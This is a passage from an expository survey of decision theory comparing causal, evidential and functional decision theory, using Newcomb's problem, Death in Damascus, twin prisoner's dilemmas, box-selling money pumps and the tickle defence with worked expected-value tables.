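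Some causalists want to do better than a standoff with one-boxers. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. In an earlier draft, Chloe objected that Erica was comparing people who had been given different opportunities. In the later draft, Chloe concludes that rational people can be recognised over the long run by the wealth they create, which may be less than the wealth they have. Newcomb's problem favours two-boxers by that measure, because whatever is in the boxes, taking both leaves a person $1,000 richer than taking one. But Chloe has to adopt a new causalist theory to secure the connection between rationality and creating wealth.

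The taunt can also be turned against EDT. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play about two professors, one of whom, a causalist, puts his finger into every electrical outlet he passes. Each outlet has a brain scanner that predicts whether the person approaching will touch it. If the scanner predicts a touch, touching brings a shock and walking past brings a slightly worse one. If it predicts no touch, touching brings a pleasant melody and walking past brings nothing. Touching is better either way, so the causalist always touches. He gets a shock every time, and nobody has yet heard the melody.

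His evidentialist colleague prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. A week earlier, a device predicted whether the colleague would fire. If it predicted that she would, it left the visitor alone. Otherwise, it gave the visitor twenty shocks. Firing is therefore excellent evidence that the visitor will have suffered only one shock in total. The visitor remembers the previous week and, whatever happened then, would rather not have another shock. She offers to say what she remembers, but the colleague covers her own ears because the answer would make firing pointless.

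Elga thinks the two situations differ only in superficial details, and suspects that those details mislead people about at least one of them. If so, neither camp gains much support from how foolish the other looks. He also lists replies a causalist could give. One is that everyone in the professor's position gets a shock anyway, so the professor is right to prefer the milder one. Another is that the professor may well deserve criticism for not becoming someone who leaves outlets alone, or for working in such a building, but that these are different faults from choosing wrongly at the outlet.

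This distinction between an act and the disposition behind it also bears on a rejoinder by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A blog post, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, quotes his principle that a rational agent never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". Rachel, who two-boxes, seems to envy only Irene's choice to one-box. A causalist will say that Rachel envies the disposition the predictor found in Irene. Rachel would gladly have become a one-boxer before the prediction, but becoming one afterwards would cost her $1,000.

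### When expecting an act makes it look worse

A two-boxer can at least be at peace with her decision. Once she expects to take both boxes, she becomes nearly certain that the opaque one is empty, and taking both still looks better. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing then has a causal score of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. In Death in Damascus, the man's decision undermines itself. Suppose that Death is also right 99% of the time and cannot foresee how a coin will land, that the man's life is worth $1,000 and that travel is free. The causal scores depend on what he expects to do:

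| What the man expects to do | Causal score of staying | Causal score of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $10 | $990 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $990 | $10 |
| Toss a fair coin | $500 | $500 |

A policy is ratifiable if it is still causally best once the agent expects to follow it. Staying is not ratifiable, because a man who expects to stay would rather flee, and fleeing fails in the same way. Tossing the coin is ratifiable. If he expects to toss it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so staying, fleeing and tossing all have an expected value of $500 and he has no reason to change his mind. William Harper made this point in 1986. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the trip to Aleppo costs $1, so the ratifiable mixture makes staying very slightly more likely than fleeing.

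Only two-boxing is ratifiable, since someone who expects to one-box thinks the box is probably full and would rather have the extra thousand too. For the same reason, only defecting is ratifiable against a twin. The instability doesn't require a predictor. Suppose two exact copies each get $1,000 if they end up in different cities and nothing if they meet. A copy that decides on Damascus has reason to expect the other there and to prefer Aleppo. If each tosses its own coin, they end up in different cities half the time.

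In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) defends CDT by treating deliberation as a process that takes time and produces evidence. If the man has no coin and begins by leaning towards Aleppo, his leaning is evidence that Death is probably going there, so he begins to lean back towards Damascus. Under plausible assumptions about how he revises his beliefs, he ends up thinking that he is equally likely to go to either city, and that Death is too. CDT then ranks the two choices equally, and he simply picks one. Armendt argues that CDT never required the man to act on his first inclination, because a rational choice has to rest on everything the agent believes when he makes it.

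Armendt uses the same idea against an example that Andy Egan published in 2007. Mary is wondering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and holding her fire is worth 0. She is a good shot, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. At first she doubts that she will shoot, so she doubts that she has the lesion, and CDT favours shooting. Egan thought shooting was plainly irrational. Armendt answers that once Mary starts to favour shooting, she has evidence of the lesion, and with her new beliefs CDT favours holding fire. The options tie when she thinks a shot is as likely to miss as to hit.

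Not all causalists think that a good decision must still look best once the agent expects to make it. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) holds that in a version of Death in Damascus, one act is the rational choice even though it isn't ratifiable in this sense. By contrast, Soares and Levinstein consider problems of this type decisive objections to both CDT and EDT.

Even if Armendt is right about how the man should deliberate, a difficulty remains. At the point of balance, each city has a causal score of $500. But if Death can foresee which one the man will pick, an onlooker would value the man's prospects at $10, and a clever seller can make money from the difference.

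### Paying for an empty box

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale of two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she did not expect him to buy. Both believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75, and he has no source of randomness that she cannot predict.

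If he buys a box, it has a 25% chance of containing the $3. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

Under CDT, the buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second. Each box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the first contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. At least one box therefore has a causal score of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys a box. Once he pays, he believes, as the seller does, that the box he bought is probably empty.

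| | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Better-looking box, scored by CDT before the choice | At least +$0.50 |
| Either box, given that he buys it | −$0.25 |
| No box | $0 |

This is worse for the causalist than Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer could say that there was no million for her to take, but the buyer knows he can keep his dollar by walking away. He can't appeal to wealth creation either, because three times in four he would have been a dollar better off buying no box, and over many sales he loses an average of 25 cents per purchase.

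Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer then regards his Tuesday purchase as he would anyone else's and expects it to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have avoided any loss by refusing both offers. He would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

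The buyer's twin could serve as the predictor. The seller could have the twin choose first in another room, then put $3 in each box the twin doesn't choose. If the twin's choice matches the buyer's three times in four, the calculations are the same.

### How causalists can reply

The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection a causalist might make that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will take, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. One of the boxes then has a causal score of at least 5 cents, but buying it loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are fairly predictable even when it hurts them, citing an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. Anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.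 Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider the reply that CDT was never meant for such cases, and find it odd because the theory's supporters prize its answer to Newcomb's problem. If the buyer can toss a coin, the outcome depends on how the seller treats people who toss coins.

Armendt's point about current beliefs resolves Egan's example more easily than this one. Suppose the buyer takes his own leanings into account and ends up equally inclined to buy either box. Suppose also that whenever the seller is wrong, she has predicted the other box. He then thinks each box has a 50% chance of containing money, so each has a causal score of $0.50, while buying nothing scores $0. Deliberation leaves him indifferent between the boxes but gives him no reason to decline both.

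The buyer might refuse a box out of caution. Solomon makes this defence in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* for The Frustrater, a close relative of the box sale. To a buyer who is evenly torn, a box is a gamble between gaining $2 and losing $1, which a cautious person could refuse. But a more accurate seller can offer a more tempting gamble. If she is right 99% of the time, she can put in $50 and still make an average profit of 50 cents. The buyer then sees even odds of gaining $49 or losing $1, and would have to be extremely cautious to refuse. Solomon accepts that risk aversion is not a complete defence, and calls the proper causalist response to instability an open problem.

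Ratifiability gives the buyer no guidance unless he can flip a coin. If he expects to take either box, he would rather have the other, and if he expects to take neither, he thinks both are probably full and would rather buy one. Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in letting him hold several probability distributions, some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better on every distribution. This approach preserves dominance, but he has to give up the ordinary causal score that caused the trouble.

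The $0.20 fee also raises the question of whether an agent's judgement should stay the same over time. A causalist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before a predictor scans her brain, but not afterwards. She can justify the change because the scan ends her influence over the box. Followers of EDT similarly change their minds when both boxes are transparent and they see what is inside. In the box sale, however, the prediction was made on Sunday, so the buyer has the same influence over it on Monday and Tuesday, and he does not see inside the boxes in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that he disagrees with himself only because CDT treats a choice one is making now differently from a choice one will make later.

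### A pledge the night before

With the brain scan, CDT begins to treat predictors and twins according to their histories. Suppose the agent can pay $10 on Monday night for a pledge that binds her to one-box, or to cooperate, on Tuesday afternoon. The pledge changes her brain, so anyone who examines her on Tuesday will find it, and any copy made from her on Tuesday will share it. If she does not buy it, she knows she will follow CDT on Tuesday and take the thousand.

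If a perfect predictor scans her on Tuesday morning, before filling the box, she gets $1,000 without the pledge, because he finds a two-boxer, and $1,000,000 − $10 = $999,990 with it, because he finds a one-boxer. The pledge causes the box to be full, so under CDT she should buy it at any price up to $999,000. If instead a machine copies her on Tuesday morning and she plays the twin dilemma against the copy, both defect without the pledge and get $1,000 each. With the pledge both have to cooperate, and she again ends up with $999,990.

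But the pledge loses her money if the predictor worked from her genes years ago. Let q be her probability that the box is full. She expects $1,000,000 × q − $10 with the pledge and $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 without it, so the pledge loses her $1,010 whatever q is. The result is the same with a twin who already exists on Monday night, where q is the probability that the twin will cooperate.

| | Value with the pledge | Value without it | CDT's advice on Monday |
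|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor scans her on Tuesday | $999,990 | $1,000 | Pay |
| Machine copies her on Tuesday | $999,990 | $1,000 | Pay |
| Predictor used her genes | $1,000,000 × q − $10 | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | Refuse |
| Twin already exists | $1,000,000 × q − $10 | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | Refuse |

The advice depends on whether the tie forms after the pledge, and in this table it is the same for a predictor and a twin with the same history. On Tuesday afternoon, CDT recommends the same choice in all four cases. If she could escape her pledge by then, she would pay up to $1,000 to do so, which is why the pledge has to bind her.

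Timing determines how much the pledge can affect the chance of getting the million, and a small effect is enough to justify buying it. The pledge costs $10 and gives up the $1,000, so it is worth buying if it raises that chance by more than 0.101 percentage points. If a predictor relies on genes in 99 cases out of 100 and scans the agent's brain in the other, the pledge raises the chance by one percentage point. That increase is worth $10,000, so she should buy the pledge.

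If an existing twin thinks exactly as she does and can buy the same pledge, both will refuse, both will defect, and each will get $1,000. If both paid, each would get $999,990. A causalist can see this on Monday night and will still refuse, because her paying would not cause the twin to pay. An evidentialist who knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay in all four cases, assuming that the genes and the existing twin reliably indicate whether she pledges.

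Predictors and twins respond differently if she announces her pledge. A predictor who has not yet filled the box can hear the announcement, forecast one-boxing and put the million in. An existing twin who hears it, and is free to choose, learns that she will cooperate whatever it does. It can then get $1,001,000 by defecting or $1,000,000 by cooperating. CDT and EDT both favour defecting, since the twin's choice is no longer evidence about hers. The twin therefore defects, and she loses $10. To benefit from a pledge, she needs a predictor who can find out about it or a twin who is also bound by it.

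The title of Pettit's 1988 paper calls the prisoner's dilemma an "unexploitable" Newcomb problem. If "unexploitable" means that a player cannot win the million by binding herself beforehand, the word fits a dilemma against a twin who already exists and Newcomb's problem with a predictor who used only her genes. In that sense, it does not fit a dilemma against a copy that a machine will make tomorrow.

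### Agents that redesign themselves

An agent that can edit its own program could change how it decides in general instead of buying pledges one at a time. Suppose that a program following CDT rewrites itself on 1 January. It has a causal reason to make itself one-box against any predictor who examines it after that date and cooperate with any copy made after that date. It has no such reason if the predictor examined it, or the copy was made, before then. Some writers call the resulting program "Son-of-CDT".

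The successor would always treat 1 January as a dividing line. In March it would one-box against a predictor who read its code in February, but two-box against one who read its code in December, even if he had correctly foreseen the rewrite and everything after it. It would cooperate with a copy made in February but defect against a copy made in December that rewrote itself in the same way on the same day, and each would get $1,000. A causalist can give her usual justification, that the program could not influence what others would find in it before 1 January. The drawback is that two programs with identical code may cooperate or defect depending on when they became alike.

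Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a theory that would make the rewriting unnecessary. Under "policy-CDT", the agent does at each point what she would have wanted to commit to before the problem began. In the box sale with the $0.20 fee, she would decline to pay, because refusing both offers is better for her than paying. In the original sale, which has only one decision, she would still buy a box.

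Policy-CDT also needs a rule for when a problem begins. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If the problem begins with her first decision, she should one-box, because on Thursday she would have wanted to commit to it. Without the peppermint decision, the problem would begin on Saturday, after the scan, and she should two-box. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect causalists to dislike a theory in which such a trivial decision matters so much. They were also unsure what policy-CDT should recommend if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, has to decide on Monday whether to pay the $0.20.

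## Evidential decision theory: when self-knowledge breaks the link

Someone who follows EDT thinks about what her decisions reveal instead of what they cause, as Ahmed (2021) puts it in *Evidential Decision Theory*. She does not ask when a tie formed or what produced it, so a predictor and a twin who match her equally often seem to call for the same choice. But how much a choice reveals depends on what the agent already knows, and she usually knows something about herself. If her twin resembles her only in some inclination that she can notice before she acts, she may learn as much about the twin from noticing it as she would from her act. Her act then gives her no further evidence about the twin, and EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does.

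### The case for following the evidence

To apply EDT in Newcomb's problem or the twin dilemma, the agent only needs to estimate how much more likely the million is if she leaves the thousand. She does not need a theory of causation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, counts this as an advantage because many philosophers find the notion of causal influence obscure.

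Evidentialists also doubt that two-boxers can justify their rule of holding the contents of the box fixed. Terry Horgan argued in 1981 that the justification is circular, because it appeals to what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and two-boxers work that out by holding the contents fixed. Horgan recommended acting as if the choice could influence the forecast, without believing that it does.

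*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) supports Horgan with a story about a coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. The coin is fair, but an informant with a reliable crystal ball reveals that it lands tails in 99% of the agent's bets. The expected value of betting on heads is then $1, and that of betting on tails is $49.50. Lewis himself thought that evidence of this kind should override the known chances. Price then changes the story so that the opaque box will hold a million dollars if the coin lands tails tonight, and the crystal ball shows tails for 99% of one-boxers and heads for 99% of two-boxers. Price thinks anyone who followed the crystal ball in the bet should follow it here and take one box.

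Causalists can challenge the step from the bet to the boxes. In the bet, the coin probably lands tails whichever side the agent backs, so causalists can use the information too. In the box version, the coin varies with her choice, and a two-boxer can again say that a one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Price answers that if a correlation survives the agent's own deliberation, we may as well call it causal, in which case CDT also recommends one-boxing. If causalists reserve the word "cause" for something else, he asks why causes in their sense should guide her decision. The question is fair, but causalists can also ask evidentialists why news should guide it.

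### Reasoners who think alike

Douglas Hofstadter's argument for cooperation requires neither a predictor nor an exact copy. It appeared in his 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to be played against all the others. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would make $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

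Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the matter, it must settle it the same way for everybody. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. So either all the players will cooperate and get $57 each, or all will defect and get $19 each, and each should therefore cooperate. This holds even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her 49 to 39 changes her mind about what the others wrote, without changing their answers.

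He called people who reason like this superrational. The argument assumes that the players face the same situation, that each decides by reason alone, and that each relies on the others to do the same and to rely on the others in turn. To get from "everyone will choose alike" to "I should cooperate", a player must also treat her own choice as evidence of which shared answer is correct. A causalist would reject this step. She can agree that ideal reasoners all choose alike and still hold that they all defect.

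Fourteen of the friends defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had not reasoned as Hofstadter hoped. One tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector.

Under EDT, cooperating would not necessarily have been the right choice for these friends. If each of the other players matches the agent with probability m, cooperating is worth $57 × m and defecting $95 − $76 × m, so cooperating is better only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Suppose she considers every possible share of cooperators among people like her equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one, and the chance that another player matches it is 2/3, so cooperating is worth $38 and defecting about $44. With Lewis's payoffs, the same loose resemblance would be more than enough to make cooperating the better choice.

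One of the friends, Scott Buresh, took the resemblance seriously and still defected. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and expected six or seven cooperators. With that many cooperators, defecting paid about three times as much. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had forgotten the others could make the same calculation. But Buresh had already used his inclinations as evidence about the others, and it is not obvious what more his final choice could tell him about them.

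### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used a similar idea to defend EDT against medical cases like Nozick's. In the standard example, a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to imply that someone who would enjoy smoking should abstain because abstaining would be evidence that she lacks the gene, which almost everyone thinks is bad advice.

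According to the tickle defence, the gene presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, which a person can notice before she decides. If she has the craving, she probably has the gene, and lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence of it. The defence is named after an imaginary tickle in the little finger that an agent feels exactly when the million is in the box. Eells argued that an ordinary tickle may be missing, but that a rational agent always has a "metatickle", her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires.

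*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the reasoning in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, A the act and S the state she cares about.

1. The cause affects her act only through her beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C).
2. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not-A).
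3. The act is evidence about S only by way of C, so P(S | T and A) = P(S | T).

In the last line, T screens off the act from the state. An agent who knows T assigns S the same probability given any act, so her evidential scores equal her causal scores.

Eells assumed that the common cause influences what the agent believes and wants, but doesn't significantly influence how she gets from there to a choice. Jeffrey did without common causes and appealed to what the agent believes at the end of deliberation. He applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in a remark that Huttegger (2023) quotes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Jeffrey thought that once a prisoner has settled on a preference, she knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting.

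### A twin who shares only a type

Suppose that half of all agents are cooperative types and half are uncooperative, and that each agent acts according to type with probability 0.9. The agent and her twin share a type, but each departs from it independently of the other. They make the same choice if both act according to type (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both depart from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which happens 82% of the time.

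If the agent does not know her type, cooperating raises the probability that she is cooperative from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the twin cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she defects, it is 0.18. With Lewis's payoffs, the expected payoff is $820,000 for cooperating and $180,000 + $1,000 = $181,000 for defecting.

Now suppose she learns that she is a cooperative type. The twin cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so cooperating scores $900,000 and defecting $901,000. If she learns that she is uncooperative, the scores are $100,000 and $101,000. Under EDT she should defect in both cases.

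Two predictors are each right 82% of the time. The first is right with probability 0.82 about every agent, whatever her type or action. The second only tries to read the agent's type. He reads it correctly nine times in ten, and fills the box if he thinks she is cooperative. His prediction is right if he reads her type correctly and she acts to type, or if he misreads it and she acts against it. The probabilities of these two cases also add up to 82%.

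| What the agent faces | Leave the thousand | Take the thousand | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin or either predictor, type unknown | $820,000 | $181,000 | Leave it |
| Twin, known cooperative type | $900,000 | $901,000 | Take it |
| Twin, known uncooperative type | $100,000 | $101,000 | Take it |
| Predictor right 82% of the time for both types, type known | $820,000 | $181,000 | Leave it |
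| Predictor who reads only her type, known cooperative | $900,000 | $901,000 | Take it |
| Predictor who reads only her type, known uncooperative | $100,000 | $101,000 | Take it |

The predictor who reads types belongs in the same category as the twin, even though his overall record matches the other predictor's. To tell the two predictors apart, the agent would have to compare their records on people who acted out of character. The predictor who reads types is correct for only 10% of those people, while the other is correct for 82%.

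The result also depends on the agent and her twin departing from their type independently. Suppose the agent departs from her type because of an argument that occurs to her, and the same argument always occurs to her twin. Their choices then always match, so cooperating scores $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, even if she knows that her type is cooperative. Eells at first assumed that a common cause leaves its effects independent of each other, as the type does in the table. Eells and Sober later defended EDT without this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

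Departures that are slips raise a different difficulty. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* points out that even if self-knowledge makes an agent's choices uninformative, her acts may still carry information if she doesn't always do what she chooses. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether people who intend to smoke do so. Ahmed answers that such a person can only choose whether to try, and trying tells her nothing about the gene. This seems right, and it applies to the twins too if their departures are slips.

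The figure of 0.9 cannot apply to agents who all know their types and follow EDT, because they would all defect. It must apply to a twin that acts on its inclinations without going through the agent's argument. If the twin does go through the argument, the two share their reasoning as well as their type.

### Forecasting a decision and sharing its cause

William Talbott made a related distinction in *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems* (1987). In a standard problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's decision, while in a non-standard one, she interferes with the decision to make her forecast come true. Talbott argued that common-cause examples, such as choices under genetic influence, are equivalent to the non-standard kind. He concluded that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, disagree only about standard problems.

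Twins have to be classified by analogy. A twin who shares the agent's temperament belongs with the common-cause cases, since the temperament pushes both of them towards the same act, and the two theories should agree on defecting. An exact copy is harder to classify. Its program and the agent's have a common origin, but the program does not interfere with her decision, because running it is how she decides. The copy's answer reflects the decision itself, as a genuine forecast would, so the copy is closer to the standard cases. A common cause alone does not settle the classification, since Newcomb's problem can involve one too.

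Price offers a more practical test, which is to imagine assigning agents at random to take one box or two. He recommends one-boxing if one-boxers would still get rich, as they might if the predictor were a seer who could foresee even random assignments. In the smoking case, people assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as people assigned to smoke, so the agent should smoke. Price concedes that any remotely realistic predictor would fail to foresee random choices, so he recommends two-boxing against one. By the same test, the agent should defect against a twin who shares only a type, because assigning the agent to cooperate would not change the twin's inclinations.

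### Deliberation that wears the correlation away

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know her inclinations, and in 1982 Brian Skyrms showed that this matters. In his model of deliberation, the agent gradually becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential score. To represent her growing self-knowledge, he let the correlation between her act and the box's contents fade as she became certain of either act.

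Let x be her probability of two-boxing, and let g be the probability of the million if she one-boxes minus its probability if she two-boxes. EDT favours one-boxing as long as g is above 0.001. Suppose, for illustration, that g = 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.8 when x is 0.5 and 0 when she is certain of either act. If she starts at x = 0.5, she moves towards one-boxing and g shrinks. When x reaches about 0.0003, g is 0.001, EDT rates the two acts equally and deliberation stops. She is then 99.97% sure that she will one-box, and her act is still correlated with the contents of the box. Skyrms had expected such an agent to be left with "nagging Eellsian doubts".

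Huttegger replies that a tie is no reason to stop thinking while there is still something to learn. In his model, the correlation fades as the agent reflects, whether or not she is close to a decision. Suppose she starts out thinking that the box is full with probability 0.9 if she one-boxes and 0.1 if she two-boxes. One-boxing scores $900,000 and two-boxing scores $101,000, so she leans towards one-boxing. As she reflects, the two probabilities converge, and once they are less than 0.001 apart, two-boxing scores higher. She then changes direction and ends up certain that she will take both boxes, as a causalist would.

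The conclusion follows from the model, but it depends mostly on the assumption that reflection removes the correlation. Huttegger does not claim that it always does. If the agent believes that a predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out, some correlation will remain. With the usual payoffs, even a very small correlation is enough for EDT to favour one-boxing. In the example, EDT favours two-boxing only once reflection has removed all but about an eighth of one per cent of the original gap.

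Huttegger thinks this leaves the two theories in conflict only in unusual cases, where an agent acts without "integrity". An agent acts with integrity, in his sense, if her choice rests entirely on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule that she endorses. If hidden factors also influence her, she is partly an observer of her own behaviour.

Khan shows that the method is less reliable for Death in Damascus, even when reflection removes the correlation completely. In her version, surviving is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the woman stays in Damascus, and b the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying scores 10 × a and fleeing scores 9 − 10 × b, so staying is better whenever a + b is more than 0.9. If a starts at 0.01 and b at 0.99, and reflection moves both towards their average at the same rate, their sum stays at 1 and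 she ends up certain to stay. A causalist who deliberates in the way described earlier would end up with a mixture, fleeing with a probability a little under a half. Other paths of reflection can lead to that mixture, but only if they end at exactly the right point. In Newcomb's problem the path doesn't matter, because once the correlation is gone, two-boxing scores $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are.

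### How much self-knowledge is enough

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide people who do not know exactly what they want. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that most people cannot fully follow CDT either, since they would have to weigh every relevant causal relationship. This is a fair way to compare ideals, but it does not help an agent who is unsure of her type.

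The twins of the 82% example show how demanding the defence is. Suppose the agent is not certain that she is a cooperative type, only very confident. Acting out of character would then make her doubt it, and so lower her estimate of the twin. Applying Bayes' theorem to the example gives these results:

| Her confidence that she is a cooperative type | How much more cooperating scores than defecting |
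|---|---|
| 50% | $639,000 |
| 99% | $64,770 |
| 99.9% | $6,054 |
| 99.99% | −$289 |
| 100% | −$1,000 |

EDT favours cooperation unless the chance that she is wrong about herself is below roughly 1 in 7,100. The figures are the same if she is confident that she is uncooperative. When the payoffs make defection more tempting, EDT favours defection at a lower level of self-knowledge. In Badici's prison version, where the gain from defecting is a ninth of what the partner's cooperation is worth, EDT favours defection once she is about 98.2% sure of her type.

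Few people know themselves to within 1 part in 7,100. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* notes that people are uncertain of their own credences and utilities, so even someone who understands decision theory perfectly may not know what she ought to do. Ahmed suggests in an earlier book that an agent could hardly apply decision theory without knowing her beliefs and desires. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about that book, Schwarz replies that the theory requires her only to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, which she can do without knowing what they are.

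He also describes a smoking case that the tickle defence does not cover. The gene gives people a craving so strong that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so they have good reason to smoke. The agent lacks both the gene and the craving, but she doesn't know this. Smoking would still be evidence to her that she has the gene, so under EDT she should abstain. The defence therefore protects EDT from the medical cases only if agents can tell what they want. The same ignorance makes cooperation with a similar twin look reasonable under EDT. Evidentialists therefore cannot easily give the same agent both the sensible advice about smoking and the attractive advice about twins, unless the correlation with her twin depends on something she cannot learn by introspection.

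### A copy that runs the whole deliberation

Self-knowledge does not break the link between an agent's act and that of an exact copy. Suppose that the agent and her copy are the same deterministic program with the same inputs, and let T be anything she has learned about herself that leaves both acts possible. The probability that the copy cooperates is 1 given T and her cooperating, and 0 given T and her defecting. Learning more about herself does not narrow this gap, because the copy has learned the same things and will respond in the same way. If she learns something that the copy doesn't know, they no longer have the same inputs and are no longer exact copies.

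As long as she is still choosing, each act remains informative about the copy. Ahmed suggests something like the view that, in the smoking case, an act stops being informative once the agent is sure what she will do. Schwarz objects that by then she has made up her mind. The evidential score of the act she has ruled out is then undefined, since it depends on a probability conditional on something she is certain will not happen.

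An agent with an exact copy is a counterexample to Huttegger's view that the theories recommend different acts only for agents who lack integrity. She can act on her beliefs, her desires and a rule she endorses, without any hidden influence, and her choice is still evidence about the copy because the copy chooses for the same reasons. Huttegger also discusses Frank Ramsey's thesis that an agent deliberating now should treat her act as irrelevant to anything in the past. That would make the predictor's forecast independent of her act, but the thesis does not obviously apply to a copy that is deciding at the same moment or will decide next week.

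Exact copies are also a problem for Price's test. Price treats a random choice as one more deliberate choice, so he expects any correlation that survives deliberation to survive random assignment. An exact copy always matches the agent when both decide by reasoning, but if each decides by tossing its own coin, they differ half the time. Someone who applies the random-assignment test will therefore defect against the copy, while someone who asks whether the correlation survives deliberation will cooperate.

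Leslie (1991) accepts the evidential conclusion in full. He imagines a universe whose other half contains a double who does whatever he does, and argues that he can get a bird killed there just by throwing a stone here. He calls the relation "quasi-causation" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. A causalist will reply that the double would have thrown its stone anyway. The two sides agree about everything the agent knows, so self-knowledge cannot settle their dispute.

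A predictor who simulates the agent's entire deliberation is in the same position as the copy, and most real cases lie between this and a shared type. Schwarz proposes a case that an experimenter might stage. A volunteer swallows a pill that stops new memories from forming for a few minutes, then sees $10 in a transparent box beside an opaque one. The experimenter says that the volunteer faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the opaque box holds $1,000 if he took one box then and nothing if he took both. The money goes to his favourite charity.

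The volunteer's self of yesterday is both his twin and the basis of the prediction. If he thinks he repeats his choices 82% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $820 and two-boxing $190. Noticing today that he is greedy or trusting removes the part of the correlation that comes from his character. If the tickle defence has just persuaded him to take both boxes, he also has to consider how likely it is that the same argument persuaded him yesterday.

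## Functional decision theory: running the same procedure and being modelled by another

Under EDT, an agent cooperates with her copy because her cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Many people who would cooperate feel they have a better reason. The copy will do whatever the agent decides, so in some sense she determines what it does. Functional decision theory (FDT) turns this idea into a rule for choosing, and its supporters apply the rule to predictors as well as copies.

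### Settling what a double does

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines having a double in a symmetrical universe. If he sees a snake creeping up on the double, he fears the matching snake that must be behind him. By running, he ensures that the double runs too, and the double likewise ensures that Leslie runs. Neither causes the other to run, since each runs out of his own fear.

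Leslie then imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica that he can watch on a screen. He waves his arms, then lunges at a button while pretending to blow his nose, and the replica matches him. He thinks nobody who had seen this would confess in the hope that the replica would stay silent. A deterministic program that faces its own copy is in the same position, even in an ordinary universe. If both receive the same inputs, the copy does whatever the program does, including anything meant to make their actions differ.

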